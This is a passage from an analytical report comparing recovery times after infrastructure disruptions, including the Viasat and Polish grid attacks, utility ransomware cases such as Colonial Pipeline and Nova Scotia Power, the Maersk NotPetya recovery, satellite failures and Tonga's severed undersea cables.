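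Viasat sold the service through distributors and did not know most of the affected customers, so the distributors had to identify the people with dead modems and supply the replacements. The attackers also obstructed the repair by flooding the network with traffic from modems they controlled, which kept customers from reconnecting. When Viasat's staff blocked the flood, the attackers switched to keeping particular terminals offline. Viasat moved the service to new infrastructure after about six months of rebuilding, according to Colaluca.

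One customer, the German manufacturer Enercon, used the satellite to monitor and control its wind turbines. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported that the outage affected 5,800 turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. Enercon said they were spread over central Europe, though press accounts, including The Record's, often place them all in Germany.

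Nobody lost electricity because of this. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, and grid operators could still limit their output, according to Enercon's statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. But Enercon's service staff could no longer see when a turbine developed a fault, so the company asked the owners to report problems.

Viasat needed hours or days to stabilise the network that the affected Enercon turbines used, but reconnecting the turbines took much longer. Enercon had secured a large stock of replacement modems, and it connected some farms through the mobile phone network instead. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that the company had still reconnected only just over half of the turbines by 22 March, 26 days after the attack. It passed 95 per cent by 19 April, after 54 days.

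Labour seems to have limited the pace of the repair. Enercon reconnected 677 wind farms in the first 26 days and another 540 in the next 28, a fairly steady pace of about 19 to 26 farms a day, whereas a repair sent over a network usually restores most users at once. Farms are also expensive to visit, since a technician may drive for hours to replace one small box. Enercon identified the lack of a backup connection at many farms as a key problem and began preparing mobile-network equipment to provide one.

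### Power cuts in Ukraine and the repairs that followed

The attacks on Ukraine's grid show the same gap between restoring a service and repairing the equipment behind it. In December 2015, attackers cut power for one to six hours by disconnecting breakers, the large switches that join parts of the grid. According to Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*, they also overwrote the software of remote terminal units, the devices through which a distant control room reads a substation's instruments and operates its breakers. The operators could therefore no longer reconnect customers remotely. The attackers also erased data on office computers to make recovery harder.

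Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. This took only hours because there were few enough substations to visit and the breakers still worked. The control equipment took much longer to repair. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully operational more than two months after the attack. The attackers had disabled devices at 16 substations, where workers still had to operate the breakers manually.

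A year later, attackers struck a single transmission substation and cut power to part of Kyiv. Staff restored power in about an hour, again by switching to manual control.

Even after the power came back, the engineers responsible for the grid had lost most of their ability to respond quickly to the next fault. Unlike a one-off repair, manual operation also needs staff every day until remote control returns. Keeping one person at each of 30 normally unstaffed substations around the clock takes 90 eight-hour shifts a day. A company can usually manage this for a week or two, but over several months, and especially in a war, the same people are needed elsewhere.

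Manual control also requires equipment that people can operate by hand and staff who know how to operate it. Ukrainian crews had both, but a company that has thoroughly automated its substations and reduced its field staff may have neither. It would then have to wait for new devices before restoring power.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms kept generating power, but the regional grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cybersecurity response team. The same day, the attackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software stopped their wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines.

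At most of the farms, the attackers installed corrupted software that made the remote terminal units restart endlessly. At others, they erased all the files on the units. A device that can't start can't accept a correction sent over the network, even if its hardware is undamaged. Engineers call disabling a device in this way "bricking". Zero Day reports that Dragos, a security firm that investigated one of the affected organisations, found units that were inoperable and beyond repair. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* says that the damage was permanent in some cases.

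The attackers also worked to delay the repair. They reset communication devices to their factory settings, changed the passwords and assigned the devices unreachable addresses. This raises t in the formula, because a technician has to travel to the site and reconfigure each device before replacing or reconnecting anything behind it. The case is good evidence that attackers target the repair, but CERT Polska did not publish how long the replacements took, so there is no recovery time to compare with Enercon's 54 days.

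Assessments differ on how close Poland came to a power cut. Polish authorities said a successful attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once. Dragos expected local outages at most from this attack, given how the Polish grid is built, but warned that suddenly losing so much generation could set off a cascade. If the farms had stopped, their operators would have had to restart them without remote control, which the attackers had destroyed.

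Zero Day's early account, like many others, linked the attack to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group blamed for the Ukrainian power cuts. But in July 2026 Britain and the European Union attributed it to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). Different groups may therefore have caused the similar damage in the two countries.

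In January 2026 the Polish government said there had been "no blackout or other negative consequences", according to Gov.pl's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026). Seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described a second plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers had stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system and locked the controllers with a password. Customers kept their heat and electricity. Maintenance was under way that day, so staff first assumed a contractor had made a mistake.

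The staff repaired most of the damage quickly because they were on site and had backups of the controllers' programs. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs, and the outage was short. One controller never started again, even after a reset. The staff began this work at about 7:30 in the morning, but the attackers remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10 and could have undone the repairs during that time.

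The resets also deleted the controllers' records of the attack, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had reached the plant. The turbine was running again for most of that time, but its owner did not know which entry point to close.

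## Are the data and backups intact? Ransomware on utilities

Staff at the second Polish heat plant could reload their controllers quickly because the backups of the programs had survived. Ransomware groups often look for backups and destroy them before encrypting anything else, because a victim with good backups has little reason to pay. If they succeed, the victim has to reconstruct its data from whatever copies remain, some of them on paper.

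### Why restoring files comes late

Victims of ransomware usually start by isolating their systems, which takes minutes or hours. They then have to find out how far the intruder got, which takes days or weeks because encryption normally comes at the end of an intrusion. Nova Scotia Power's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* describes a typical sequence. On 19 March 2025, an employee of the Canadian electricity company unknowingly installed malware by clicking on a pop-up on a compromised website. From 8 April, the intruder moved between systems using administrators' accounts and collected more passwords. The intruder began copying data on 23 April, then destroyed backups and released the ransomware on 25 April. Staff noticed only when applications stopped working, 37 days after the first infection, so investigators had to check everything the intruder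 could have touched in that time.

Next, staff rebuild the systems that control who can log in. Most large organisations keep their accounts in a central directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, which runs on servers called domain controllers. An intruder with an administrator's account can create new users, change permissions and log in to almost any machine. Staff therefore have to rebuild the directory, or establish that it is clean, and reset the passwords before they can trust anything connected to it. Until then, restored applications are of little use because nobody can log in to them.

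Only then can staff safely restore most of the backups, and they have to decide which ones to use. At Nova Scotia Power, a full server copy from 24 April might have contained the intruder's malware, while one from 18 March would have been clean but missing more than five weeks of data. Staff often compromise by reinstalling the software from scratch and taking only the data from the recent copy, which is safer but slower. Finally, they reconnect the systems in stages and watch for signs that the intruder has returned.

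A decryption key helps with only one of these steps, restoring data. It does not remove the intruder, repair the directory or show which passwords the intruder stole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolation takes 2 days, investigation 8, rebuilding the directory 5, restoring data 20 and reconnection 10, for a total of 45 days. A key that halved the time needed to restore data would save 10 days, or 22 per cent. It might save no time if the backups are good, because a decryption program has to read and rewrite every locked file, which can be slower than copying the files back.

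### Colonial Pipeline restarted in five days

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel that the US East Coast consumes. On 7 May 2021, its staff found that DarkSide had encrypted computers on the business network. They could not be sure that morning whether the attackers had also reached the separate network that controls the pumps and valves. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, a supervisor halted the pipeline to keep the malware out of the control network "if it had not already" spread there. The shutdown caused the fuel shortage. Investigators later found no sign that the attackers had reached the control network.

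Colonial operated some segments by hand, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring. It also had no dedicated ransomware plan. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that even with backups the company would have needed days to determine the extent of the damage, according to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*. He authorised a ransom before he knew how deeply the attackers had got in. Colonial paid $4.4 million, and the Justice Department recovered most of it within a month (Fortune, 2021).

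Colonial received a decryption tool for its ransom but turned out not to need it. Blount said the tool worked "to some degree" but was not a "perfect tool", according to KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm that led the response, testified that the tool had bugs but worked. His team didn't use it because working from the backups was quicker, SC Media reported.

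Johansmeyer bases the case for quick reversal largely on Colonial and gives DarkSide some of the credit for that recovery. If Carmakal is right, Colonial would probably have recovered about as fast without DarkSide's help. Johansmeyer's argument would then depend less on attackers' cooperation and more on intact backups.

Colonial restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, five days after the attack, and reported normal deliveries on 15 May. Panic buying had emptied many filling stations, and GasBuddy, a company that tracks fuel prices, still counted about 10,600 without fuel on 18 May, eleven days after the attack. DarkSide had attacked Colonial's business systems, and the company was still restoring them when Blount testified more than a month later, on 8 June, according to FCW's *Colonial CEO defends $4.3M ransomware payment* (2021).

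### Delta-Montrose lost its backups

Six months later, by contrast, Delta-Montrose Electric Association, a cooperative in rural Colorado with about 35,000 meters, lost most of its office systems and had no usable backups, though its customers never lost power. RE Magazine (2023) tells the story through the two employees who led the technical recovery.

At 5:13 a.m. on Sunday 7 November 2021, a dispatcher at the cooperative could not log in. The attacker had probably entered through a server that lacked the latest security update, then stolen an administrator's password. Within 18 minutes the attacker had disabled the phones, email, customer records, metering data, maps, file servers and Active Directory. The cooperative kept its backups at a site miles away but on the same network, so the attacker destroyed them too.

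Staff set up new email within several days and basic phone service within a week. Billing was the hardest part. The cooperative could not collect readings from its meters, so it sent no invoices for November. Customer service staff entered data by hand while other employees, including the chief executive, took turns answering the phones.

The month-long recovery in Cybersecurity Dive's headline figures is based on the cooperative's tentative plan to resume billing in early December. According to RE Magazine, staff entered data manually until they restored billing at the end of the year, and the automatic link between the metering and customer systems did not return until January 2022. The cooperative's early estimate was therefore several weeks too short. One of the two employees called recovery a moving target because they had to rebuild most systems from scratch.

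Alyssa Clemsen Roberts, then chief executive of Delta-Montrose Electric Association, said the cooperative had lost most of its historical data from the previous 20 to 25 years, according to Vumetric's *Utility biz Delta-Montrose Electric Association loses billing capability* (2021).

### Nova Scotia Power after 16 months

Nova Scotia Power serves more than half a million customers and had far more resources. It had already retained outside security experts and rehearsed its response. It also published unusually detailed progress reports because its regulator required them every month.

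Nova Scotia Power did not pay a ransom and says sanctions law made paying illegal. Its December 2025 incident report lists the affected systems, including Active Directory, the backup systems, servers, firewalls, and the software for finance, maps and customer accounts (Nova Scotia Power, 2025). The company was restoring some applications from "secure backups" and had to rebuild others, so the intruder evidently had not destroyed every copy.

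Electricity kept flowing and the meters kept recording each customer's usage, but they could no longer send readings to Nova Scotia Power. The company therefore stopped billing for almost six weeks and then sent estimated bills. The milestones below come from its filings and its *Timeline of Cyber Incident* (2026).

| Event | Date | Time since the ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discover the attack | 25 April 2025 | 0 |
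| Billing resumes, mostly with estimates | 4 June 2025 | 40 days |
| Company starts hiring 100 meter readers | 8 July 2025 | 74 days |
| First bills from reconnected meters | 23 December 2025 | 8 months |
| About half of the meters can reach the billing system | 15 January 2026 | Almost 9 months |
| Meter connections to billing restored | 31 March 2026 | 11 months |
| Late fees return | 1 October 2026 | 17 months |

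The meter readers substituted for the missing network, much like the technicians who visited Enercon's wind farms. Each had more than 5,000 customers to cover. By December 2025, about three-quarters of customers had received at least one reading since the attack, but some of the rest had received only estimates for half a year. The share of estimated bills fell back to its usual 2 per cent or so only when the meters were reporting again, according to Nova Scotia Power's *Cyber Incident Updates* (2026). The company had reconnected about half of the meters by mid-January, so the work accelerated once the underlying systems were ready (Nova Scotia Power, 2026).

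Once bills were corrected, customers who had been charged too little owed the difference. The company offered to spread large balances over as long as 24 months, so some customers may still be paying in 2028. In July 2026 about 9 per cent of customers were behind on their payments, roughly twice the share before the attack, according to Stevens (2026), in *Nova Scotia Power Inc. says late fees will return for first time*. The estimated bills and the pause in late fees and disconnections probably both contributed.

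Suppliers also waited to be paid. The company had 1,690 invoices on hold before the attack and 7,869 in November 2025, nearly half of them more than 90 days old. By July 2026 the number had fallen to 1,481, below the pre-attack level. It rose to 2,662 in August after the company moved its purchasing to new financial software.

In an update that month, Nova Scotia Power (2026) said most of the restoration was complete. But it did not expect to finish the online customer portal until 27 October or the phone-recording system until 5 November, more than 18 months after the attack. Customers had been able to log in to the portal since June 2025. The company blamed the portal's latest delay on late deliveries from software suppliers and a shortage of its own staff.

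Its forecasts were often too optimistic. In mid-December 2025 it listed its fuel-management and plant-data software as 90 per cent complete and due by the end of the month, but did not complete it until 22 June 2026. Such percentages can mislead because the last part of a restoration often includes connecting to other systems that may not be ready.

Restoring the old systems alone would probably have taken less than the 18 months, because Nova Scotia Power also replaced some of them with newer products and added security controls. But some of this extra work is a normal part of recovery, since few victims would want to rebuild exactly the network that the intruder had broken into.

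The company could replace some lost files by redoing the work. For example, after losing access to the files behind an economic analysis of a new power line to New Brunswick, it reran the model with the same assumptions. The new results differed from the originals by less than 0.5 per cent of total system cost. This method works for calculations whose inputs survive, but it can't recover records such as twenty years of correspondence.

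### Why water and power usually keep flowing

In both electricity cases, the attackers took over the business network, but the systems that deliver power ran separately. The same separation protected Romania's national water agency, which manages rivers and dams, in December 2025. According to DNSC (2025), the country's cybersecurity directorate, ransomware compromised about 1,000 systems at the agency and at 10 of its 11 regional river-basin offices. The compromised systems included mapping and database servers, email, DNS servers and workstations. The attackers locked files with BitLocker, the encryption tool that comes with Windows.

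Staff continued to operate the dams on site, taking instructions from dispatchers by phone and radio. Flood forecasting also continued. The attackers demanded contact within seven days, and the DNSC repeated its advice that victims not negotiate. It asked the public not to contact the agency's technical staff, so that they could concentrate on the repair. Its statement of 22 December gave no date for restoring the systems, so the case is evidence about water service delivery, not recovery time.

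A cyberattack hit Conpet, Romania's oil pipeline operator, in early February 2026. The company lost business systems but kept pumping normally, according to ThaiCERT's *Conpet, Romania’s National Oil Pipeline Operator, Reports Cyberattack Impacting Business Systems* (2026). Colonial had stopped pumping in a broadly similar position. The two companies may have differed in how well they could tell that their control networks were safe, but Conpet has published too little to confirm this.

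| Organisation | Delivery | Business systems |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Stopped for 5 days as a precaution | Restoration continued after a month |
| Delta-Montrose, 2021 | Never stopped | Billing returned after about 8 weeks; most historical data lost |
| Nova Scotia Power, 2025 | Never stopped | Normal billing after 11 months; last projects due after 18 |
| Romania's water agency, 2025 | Never stopped | No published date |
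| Conpet, 2026 | Never stopped | No published date |

A utility can deliver power for a long time without sending a bill, but not indefinitely. If 35,000 customers each owe $100 a month, two months without billing leave the utility $7 million short, and it still has to pay for electricity and wages. Customers eventually pay most of what they owe, so a loan can cover the gap.

The loss of office systems can also slow the response to the next emergency. Delta-Montrose's dispatchers tracked power cuts on paper wall maps because their outage-management software was down. Doing so would have been much harder in a major storm. Nova Scotia Power seems to have avoided this problem. It reported no effect on how long or how often customers lost power, or on the share who got it back within 48 hours.

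### Maersk's surviving copy and Ireland's free key

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, shows how much a recovery can depend on the directory. On 27 June 2017, NotPetya spread through its network within minutes. NotPetya looked like ransomware but was a wiper, since victims could not recover their files by paying. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk found backups of almost all its servers, made between three and seven days before the attack, but no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that hold the directory.

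Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, and each could replace any of the others because they constantly copied one another's data. That protected the company against the failure of a few machines, but NotPetya wiped all of them at once except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The Ghana office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, so an employee carried the controller's drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to London.

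Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but full restoration took longer. Ports took more than a week to work anywhere near normally, and some staff spent about two months rebuilding the software. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Without the power cut in Ghana, it would have had to recreate the directory by hand before most of those machines were useful.

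A criminal group called Conti encrypted the systems of Ireland's public health service on 14 May 2021, eight weeks after an employee opened a malicious attachment. The service shut down its entire network to contain the damage. Six days later the attackers posted a working decryption key online without receiving a ransom. The consultancy PwC described what happened next in an independent review for the health service, which makes this one of the best cases for judging how much a decryption key helps recovery.

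| Stage | Date | Time since the encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers release the key | 20 May 2021 | 6 days |
| About three-quarters of servers decrypted | Late June 2021 | About 6 weeks |
| All servers decrypted; 1,075 of 1,087 applications restored | 21 September 2021 | 130 days |

Staff had to test the key, clean and decrypt servers, and bring back applications in an order that hospitals could use. Decrypting the last quarter of the servers took almost three months, about twice as long as the first three-quarters. One likely reason is that staff started with the most important systems and had less need to hurry afterwards.

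The key was still extremely valuable in Ireland, mainly because it prevented permanent data loss, though it did little to speed up recovery. The health service copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC thought it highly likely that much of the data would have been lost without the key. Colonial had good backups, and the key it bought neither prevented data loss nor sped up recovery.

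### A fire with no attacker

Backups can also be missing because nobody made them. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were preparing to move it. The fire and the precautionary shutdown took down hundreds of public services, including postal banking and government websites.

Officials first counted 647 affected systems, then corrected the number to 709 after they recovered the software that kept the inventory. Until then, they had spent nearly two weeks restoring systems without a complete list of what was missing. By 9 October they had restored 193 of the 709, or 27 per cent. They restored nearly all by mid-November and the rest, which they moved to another data centre in Daegu, by the end of December.

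No intruder was hiding in the network, so staff could skip much of the investigation that slows recovery from ransomware. Recovery still took about three months because many machines had burned or needed cleaning, and the surviving systems often depended on ones that had been lost.

The fire also destroyed the G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept their working files. Officials hoped to retrieve final documents from a separate approval system, but drafts and notes that existed only on the G-Drive were gone. The drive held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup because, they said, it was too large and too slow to copy elsewhere.

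The size alone does not explain the decision well. Copying 858 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about eight days at full speed, and later backups would need to copy only changed files. Slow storage could have stretched the first copy to weeks or months, but even an old copy would have saved most of the files.

### How long utilities usually need

The best survey figures on energy and water companies come from Sophos, which sells security software and recovery services and so has an interest in making ransomware look serious. In early 2024 it surveyed 275 technical managers at energy, oil and gas, and utility companies in 14 countries. About two-thirds said ransomware had hit their organisation in the previous year.

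| Time to full recovery, energy and water | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 41 per cent | 20 per cent |
| More than a month | 36 per cent | 55 per cent |

Across all industries in the 2024 survey, only about a third of victims took more than a month to recover. Energy and water companies may be slower because they have more old equipment and are more cautious about reconnecting it. The 2024 figures are based on fewer than 200 victims, so each could be off by six or seven percentage points by chance. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as full recovery, so a manager at Nova Scotia Power could reasonably have answered 40 days, 11 months or 18 months.

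Recovery may have become faster since then. In Sophos's 2025 survey of all industries, 53 per cent of victims recovered within a week, up from 35 per cent the year before. But most of those victims were not utilities, and neither survey followed utilities through a recovery as long as Nova Scotia Power's.

In the 2024 survey, nearly every energy and water company that had been attacked said the attackers had tried to compromise its backups, and 79 per cent of those attempts succeeded, the highest rate of any industry. If that is roughly right, a utility planning for ransomware should expect to begin recovery with damaged backups, as Delta-Montrose did, unless it keeps a copy that its own administrators cannot delete over the network.

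## Lost satellites, cut cables and destroyed equipment

An organisation that loses its data can usually start rebuilding on the computers it still has, but one that loses equipment has to find a substitute or wait for a new one. Satellites, undersea cables and large transformers are among the slowest pieces of infrastructure to replace, yet their users have often regained service years before the owner replaced the lost equipment.

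### Working satellites with faulty ground systems

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the orbits that the satellites broadcast. At 21:15 UTC on 1 April 2014, every satellite in GLONASS, the Russian system, began broadcasting wrong orbits because controllers had uploaded bad data. *GLONASS in April, What Went Wrong* (Beutler, Dach and colleagues, 2014) reports errors of up to 200 kilometres in each of three dimensions. According to GPS World's *GLONASS Fumbles Forward*, controllers could reset each satellite only as it passed over a station on Russian territory, so the repair took nearly 12 hours.

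Beutler and colleagues put the end slightly earlier, at about 07:30. Two satellites were broadcasting correctly again after an hour, so the controllers probably had good data ready early and spent much of the night waiting for the other satellites to come into range.

Galileo, the European navigation system, was down for much longer in July 2019, although its satellites were also sound. The fault was in equipment that generates the system's time and predicts the satellites' orbits. According to DLR (2019), the German aerospace centre, it affected both control centres, in Italy and Germany, so having two did not help. DLR attributes the delay to the system's complexity and the need to work out how the faults depended on one another. De Selding reports in *Galileo July outage caused by 'mishandling & improper installation of equipment'* that an independent inquiry blamed mistakes staff made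 with equipment during an upgrade.

Galileo's navigation and timing services were out for six days according to the European GNSS Service Centre, or about seven days by the European Commission's dates, 10 to 17 July. Inside GNSS's *Lessons to be Learned from Galileo Signal Outage*, which gives the Commission's dates, also describes an earlier fault in the ground software of GPS, the American system. Engineers fixed that fault within six hours, though some users had trouble for twelve.

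Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, went down on 24 July 2025 and had mostly recovered after about two and a half hours. Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) quotes a company executive who blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Starlink has thousands of satellites in low orbit and can lose a few without most customers noticing, but all of them relied on the same software. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) found that customers' terminals reconnected gradually and in no clear regional pattern, as one would expect from a control plane restarting across a network of moving satellites.

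A bad update can also switch off a healthy satellite. On 6 October 2011, Anik F2, a Canadian communications satellite, shut itself down during a routine manoeuvre and turned towards the sun to keep its power. Telesat (2011), the operator, traced this to a recent update from the manufacturer and restored service that evening and overnight. Many satellites have a "safe mode" like this, which interrupts service but gives engineers time to send a correction from the ground.

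### Satellites that operators recovered

The Canadian communications satellites Anik E1 and E2 each used a spinning wheel to keep their antennas pointed at the ground, and each had a second wheel in reserve. On 20 January 1994, E1 began to spin out of control. Forty northern communities lost telephone service, and a news agency could not reach hundreds of newspapers and radio stations. The operator, Telesat, switched on the reserve wheel and had E1 back in service after about seven hours.

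Little more than an hour later E2 failed in the same way, and its reserve wheel did not work. *Anik-E1 and E2 satellite failures of January 1994 revisited* (Lam, Boteler and colleagues, 2012) attributes both failures to fast electrons in the space around Earth, which can build up charge inside a satellite until a spark damages its circuits. E2 carried nearly all of Canada's broadcast television. Telesat moved the traffic to E1 and to American satellites, and about 100,000 people had to re-aim their home dishes by hand. Most services returned within a day and a half and the rest within three days.

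Recovering E2 itself took more than six months. No technician could reach its broken wheels, so engineers built a substitute on the ground, with stations that tracked the satellite's movement and software that fired its thrusters for a few milliseconds every few minutes. They regained full control on 21 June and restored full commercial service on 1 August. E2 then worked until 2005, longer than its designers had planned. The ground system cost 7 million Canadian dollars. E2, which Telesat had not insured, had cost 290.5 million to build and launch.

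Galaxy 15, an American television satellite owned by Intelsat, stopped obeying commands on 5 April 2010 but kept transmitting. It drifted past other operators' satellites, and its signals could have drowned out theirs. *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) reports that the companies coordinated 15 fly-bys with very little effect on service. The Secure World Foundation (2011) records a brief interruption to the US National Weather Service's satellite data on 6 December.

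Intelsat's own customers hardly noticed, because the company moved them to a spare satellite already in orbit, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. Engineers could not reset Galaxy 15, but in December it lost its lock on the sun, its batteries ran down, and the loss of power reset it. Clark dates the reset to 17 December and the Secure World Foundation to 23 December. Intelsat had the satellite working normally by 27 December, almost nine months after the fault.

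Investigators concluded that static electricity had disrupted Galaxy 15's software but had not damaged its hardware. Intelsat has since changed the software on its satellites of this model so that their transmitters turn off automatically after 21 days without a command. This change would have shortened Galaxy 15's interference by about eight months.

### Galaxy IV and 40 million pagers

In 1998, a message to a typical American pager went by phone line to the paging company, up to a satellite, and down to thousands of local transmitters, each with its own dish. Most large paging companies used the same satellite, Galaxy IV. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 19 May, the computer that kept it pointed at Earth failed, and so did the backup. The satellite began to rotate, and about 40 million people lost their pager service. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Problem Cuts Service to 90% of Pagers*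 describes a cardiologist who was spending the night at the hospital because staff could not act without first calling the doctor.

PanAmSat, the owner, could still send commands to Galaxy IV and receive data from it, according to the company's statement in The RF Page's *RF Current* (1998). Unlike Facebook's engineers in 2021, PanAmSat's still had access, but the satellite had no working computer to point it. According to *Storms from the Sun* (Carlowicz, 2002), PanAmSat and the manufacturer later said that tiny crystals of tin had short-circuited the main computer and that a random event they could not explain had disabled the backup. Some space scientists blamed solar storms instead, and nobody could bring the satellite back to check.

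PanAmSat moved the paging companies to two of its other satellites. Pointing the uplink stations at the new satellites was fairly simple, but every transmitter's dish still pointed at Galaxy IV. RCR Wireless' *Sky Falls on Pager Service* lists five companies with a total of 20,500 transmitters, and technicians had to adjust each one by hand. If each took two hours, including the drive, and technicians worked 12-hour days, finishing in three days would have required about 1,140 people. The companies worked around the clock and lent one another staff. They started with the largest cities, so some rural customers waited into the following week.

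| Event | Time since the failure |
|---|---|
| SkyTel's one-way pagers work again | 10 minutes |
| First customers of the other affected companies have service | About 6 hours |
| Most customers have service | Within 3 days |
| Another satellite, Galaxy VI, is due in the old position | 8 days |
| A new satellite, Galaxy IVR, is in service | Almost 26 months |

SkyTel recovered quickly because its transmitters could receive from a second satellite without adjustment. If Galaxy IV did not respond within 72 seconds, messages went to the second one. The Los Angeles Times reported that other paging companies had considered backups but thought them too expensive for such an unlikely failure.

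With Galaxy VI moved into the vacant position, dishes still pointed there would work again without anyone having to visit them. But a satellite takes days to move, and the paging companies could re-aim most of their dishes sooner. PanAmSat later used Galaxy XI as a stopgap in that position until Galaxy IVR took over in mid-2000, according to Energy Daily's *Panamsat Turns On New Galaxy GEO Bird* (2000).

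Pagers had also stopped working in September 1995, when an operator in Tulsa mistakenly sent a command that turned off thousands of satellite receivers. Millions of people lost service, but for less than a day. The two outages are fairly comparable because they affected the same industry and the same kind of equipment. In 1995 the dishes still pointed at a working satellite, which probably explains much of the difference in recovery time.

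### Why service returns years before the satellite does

Replacing a lost satellite takes years because the new one has to be built, tested and launched. Users can get service back much sooner if another satellite already in orbit has room for their traffic, covers the same area and uses the same frequencies. The operator can then redirect the signals in hours, and any further delay comes mostly from antennas on the ground. Most users stop noticing the loss long before the new satellite restores the operator's capacity.

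Intelsat 29e began leaking propellant late on 7 April 2019, and a second fault ended the attempt to save it. The cause may have been a tiny meteoroid impact, or faulty wiring combined with solar activity (Howell, *Boeing-built communications satellite breaks up in orbit. 'Total loss,' operator says*). By 18 April, Intelsat had provided alternatives for most of the disrupted services, using its own and other operators' satellites (Intelsat, *Customers Transitioning to Restoration Capacity*, 2019).

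Replacing Intelsat 29e took four years. Forrester (2020), in *Intelsat changes plan for lost I-29e satellite*, reported that Intelsat planned to launch a replacement in 2022 and had leased an old Spanish satellite to fill the gap. The replacement, Intelsat 40e, launched on 7 April 2023 and was due to enter service that May, according to APSCC's *Intelsat 40e High Throughput Satellite Successfully Launched* (2023). It is only a partial replacement because it covers only North America, while Intelsat 29e also served South America.

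Intelsat 33e broke up on 19 October 2024. Intelsat (2024) declared it a total loss two days later and said it was already moving customers to other satellites. Forrester (2024) reported in *Intelsat 33e breaks up into pieces* that Intelsat asked the US regulator for permission to use three satellites from other operators, two owned by SES and one by India's space agency. Intelsat 33e was uninsured, according to SpaceNews (2024). The break-up also left dozens of pieces of debris, which will remain a hazard to other satellites long after Intelsat's customers have moved because there is practically no air at that height to slow them down.

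| Outage | Cause | Users have service | Capacity restored or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS, 2014 | Bad orbit data | 1 to 12 hours | Nothing to replace |
| Galileo, 2019 | Faulty ground equipment | 6 to 7 days | No satellite to replace |
| Starlink, 2025 | Core network software | About 2.5 hours | Nothing to replace |
| Anik E1, 1994 | Damaged wheel electronics | About 7 hours | About 7 hours |
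| Anik E2, 1994 | The same, and no working reserve | 1.5 to 3 days | More than 6 months |
| Galaxy 15, 2010 | Static electricity upset the software | Hardly any interruption | Almost 9 months to regain control |
| Galaxy IV, 1998 | Both pointing computers failed | 10 minutes to more than 3 days | Almost 26 months |
| Intelsat 29e, 2019 | Propellant leak | Alternatives for most services within 11 days | 4 years, in part |
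| Intelsat 33e, 2024 | Break-up in orbit | Move under way after 2 days | Unknown |

Galileo's users waited longer for service to return than most of Galaxy IV's, even though Galileo had lost no satellites. Having a spare to switch to matters more to users than whether the original can be repaired. But spare capacity is only enough if few satellites fail at once. Telesat could move much of E2's traffic to E1 because E1 had recovered an hour earlier. If E1's reserve wheel had failed too, Telesat would have needed capacity elsewhere for both satellites' traffic.

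### Tonga's two cables

On 15 January 2022, an undersea volcano erupted and broke both of Tonga's submarine cables, the international one to Fiji and the domestic one to the island groups of Ha'apai and Vava'u. Cloudflare's *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* (2022) shows traffic returning to about its earlier level on 22 February. The domestic cable did not carry traffic again until 12 July 2023, according to Matangi Tonga's *Tonga's domestic submarine cable repaired after HTHH destruction* (2023).

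| | International cable | Domestic cable |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it worked again | 38 days | 543 days |
| Repair work once the ship was there | 20 days | 7 days |
| New cable used | 92 km | 108 km |

The second repair used more cable and took about a third as long, so the work at sea was not the reason the outer islands waited 14 times longer. The international cable had broken into pieces along some 90 kilometres. The repair ship, the Reliance, was 2,920 miles away in Papua New Guinea and needed ten days to arrive, according to the Commonwealth Telecommunications Organisation. DW's *Tonga reconnects to internet after volcano eruption* (2022) reports that the crew then took 20 days to replace the damaged section. That leaves about eight days for everything else, such as preparing the ship and loading the cable.

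Tonga had trouble finding enough cable of the right type for the domestic repair, Talanoa o Tonga reports. A ship arrived with the cable on 5 July 2023 and the crew finished in a week, according to Islands Business' *Tonga Domestic submarine cable repair completed* (2023), so the work took little more than 1 per cent of the outage.

Cable owners usually store some spare cable, but they plan for damage from anchors and fishing gear, which tend to damage short stretches. Tonga had faults on both cables in early 2019 as well. The same ship found the second fault on 30 January while dealing with the first, and both cables were working by 14 February, according to APNIC's *What is the cost of relying on a single cable* (2019).

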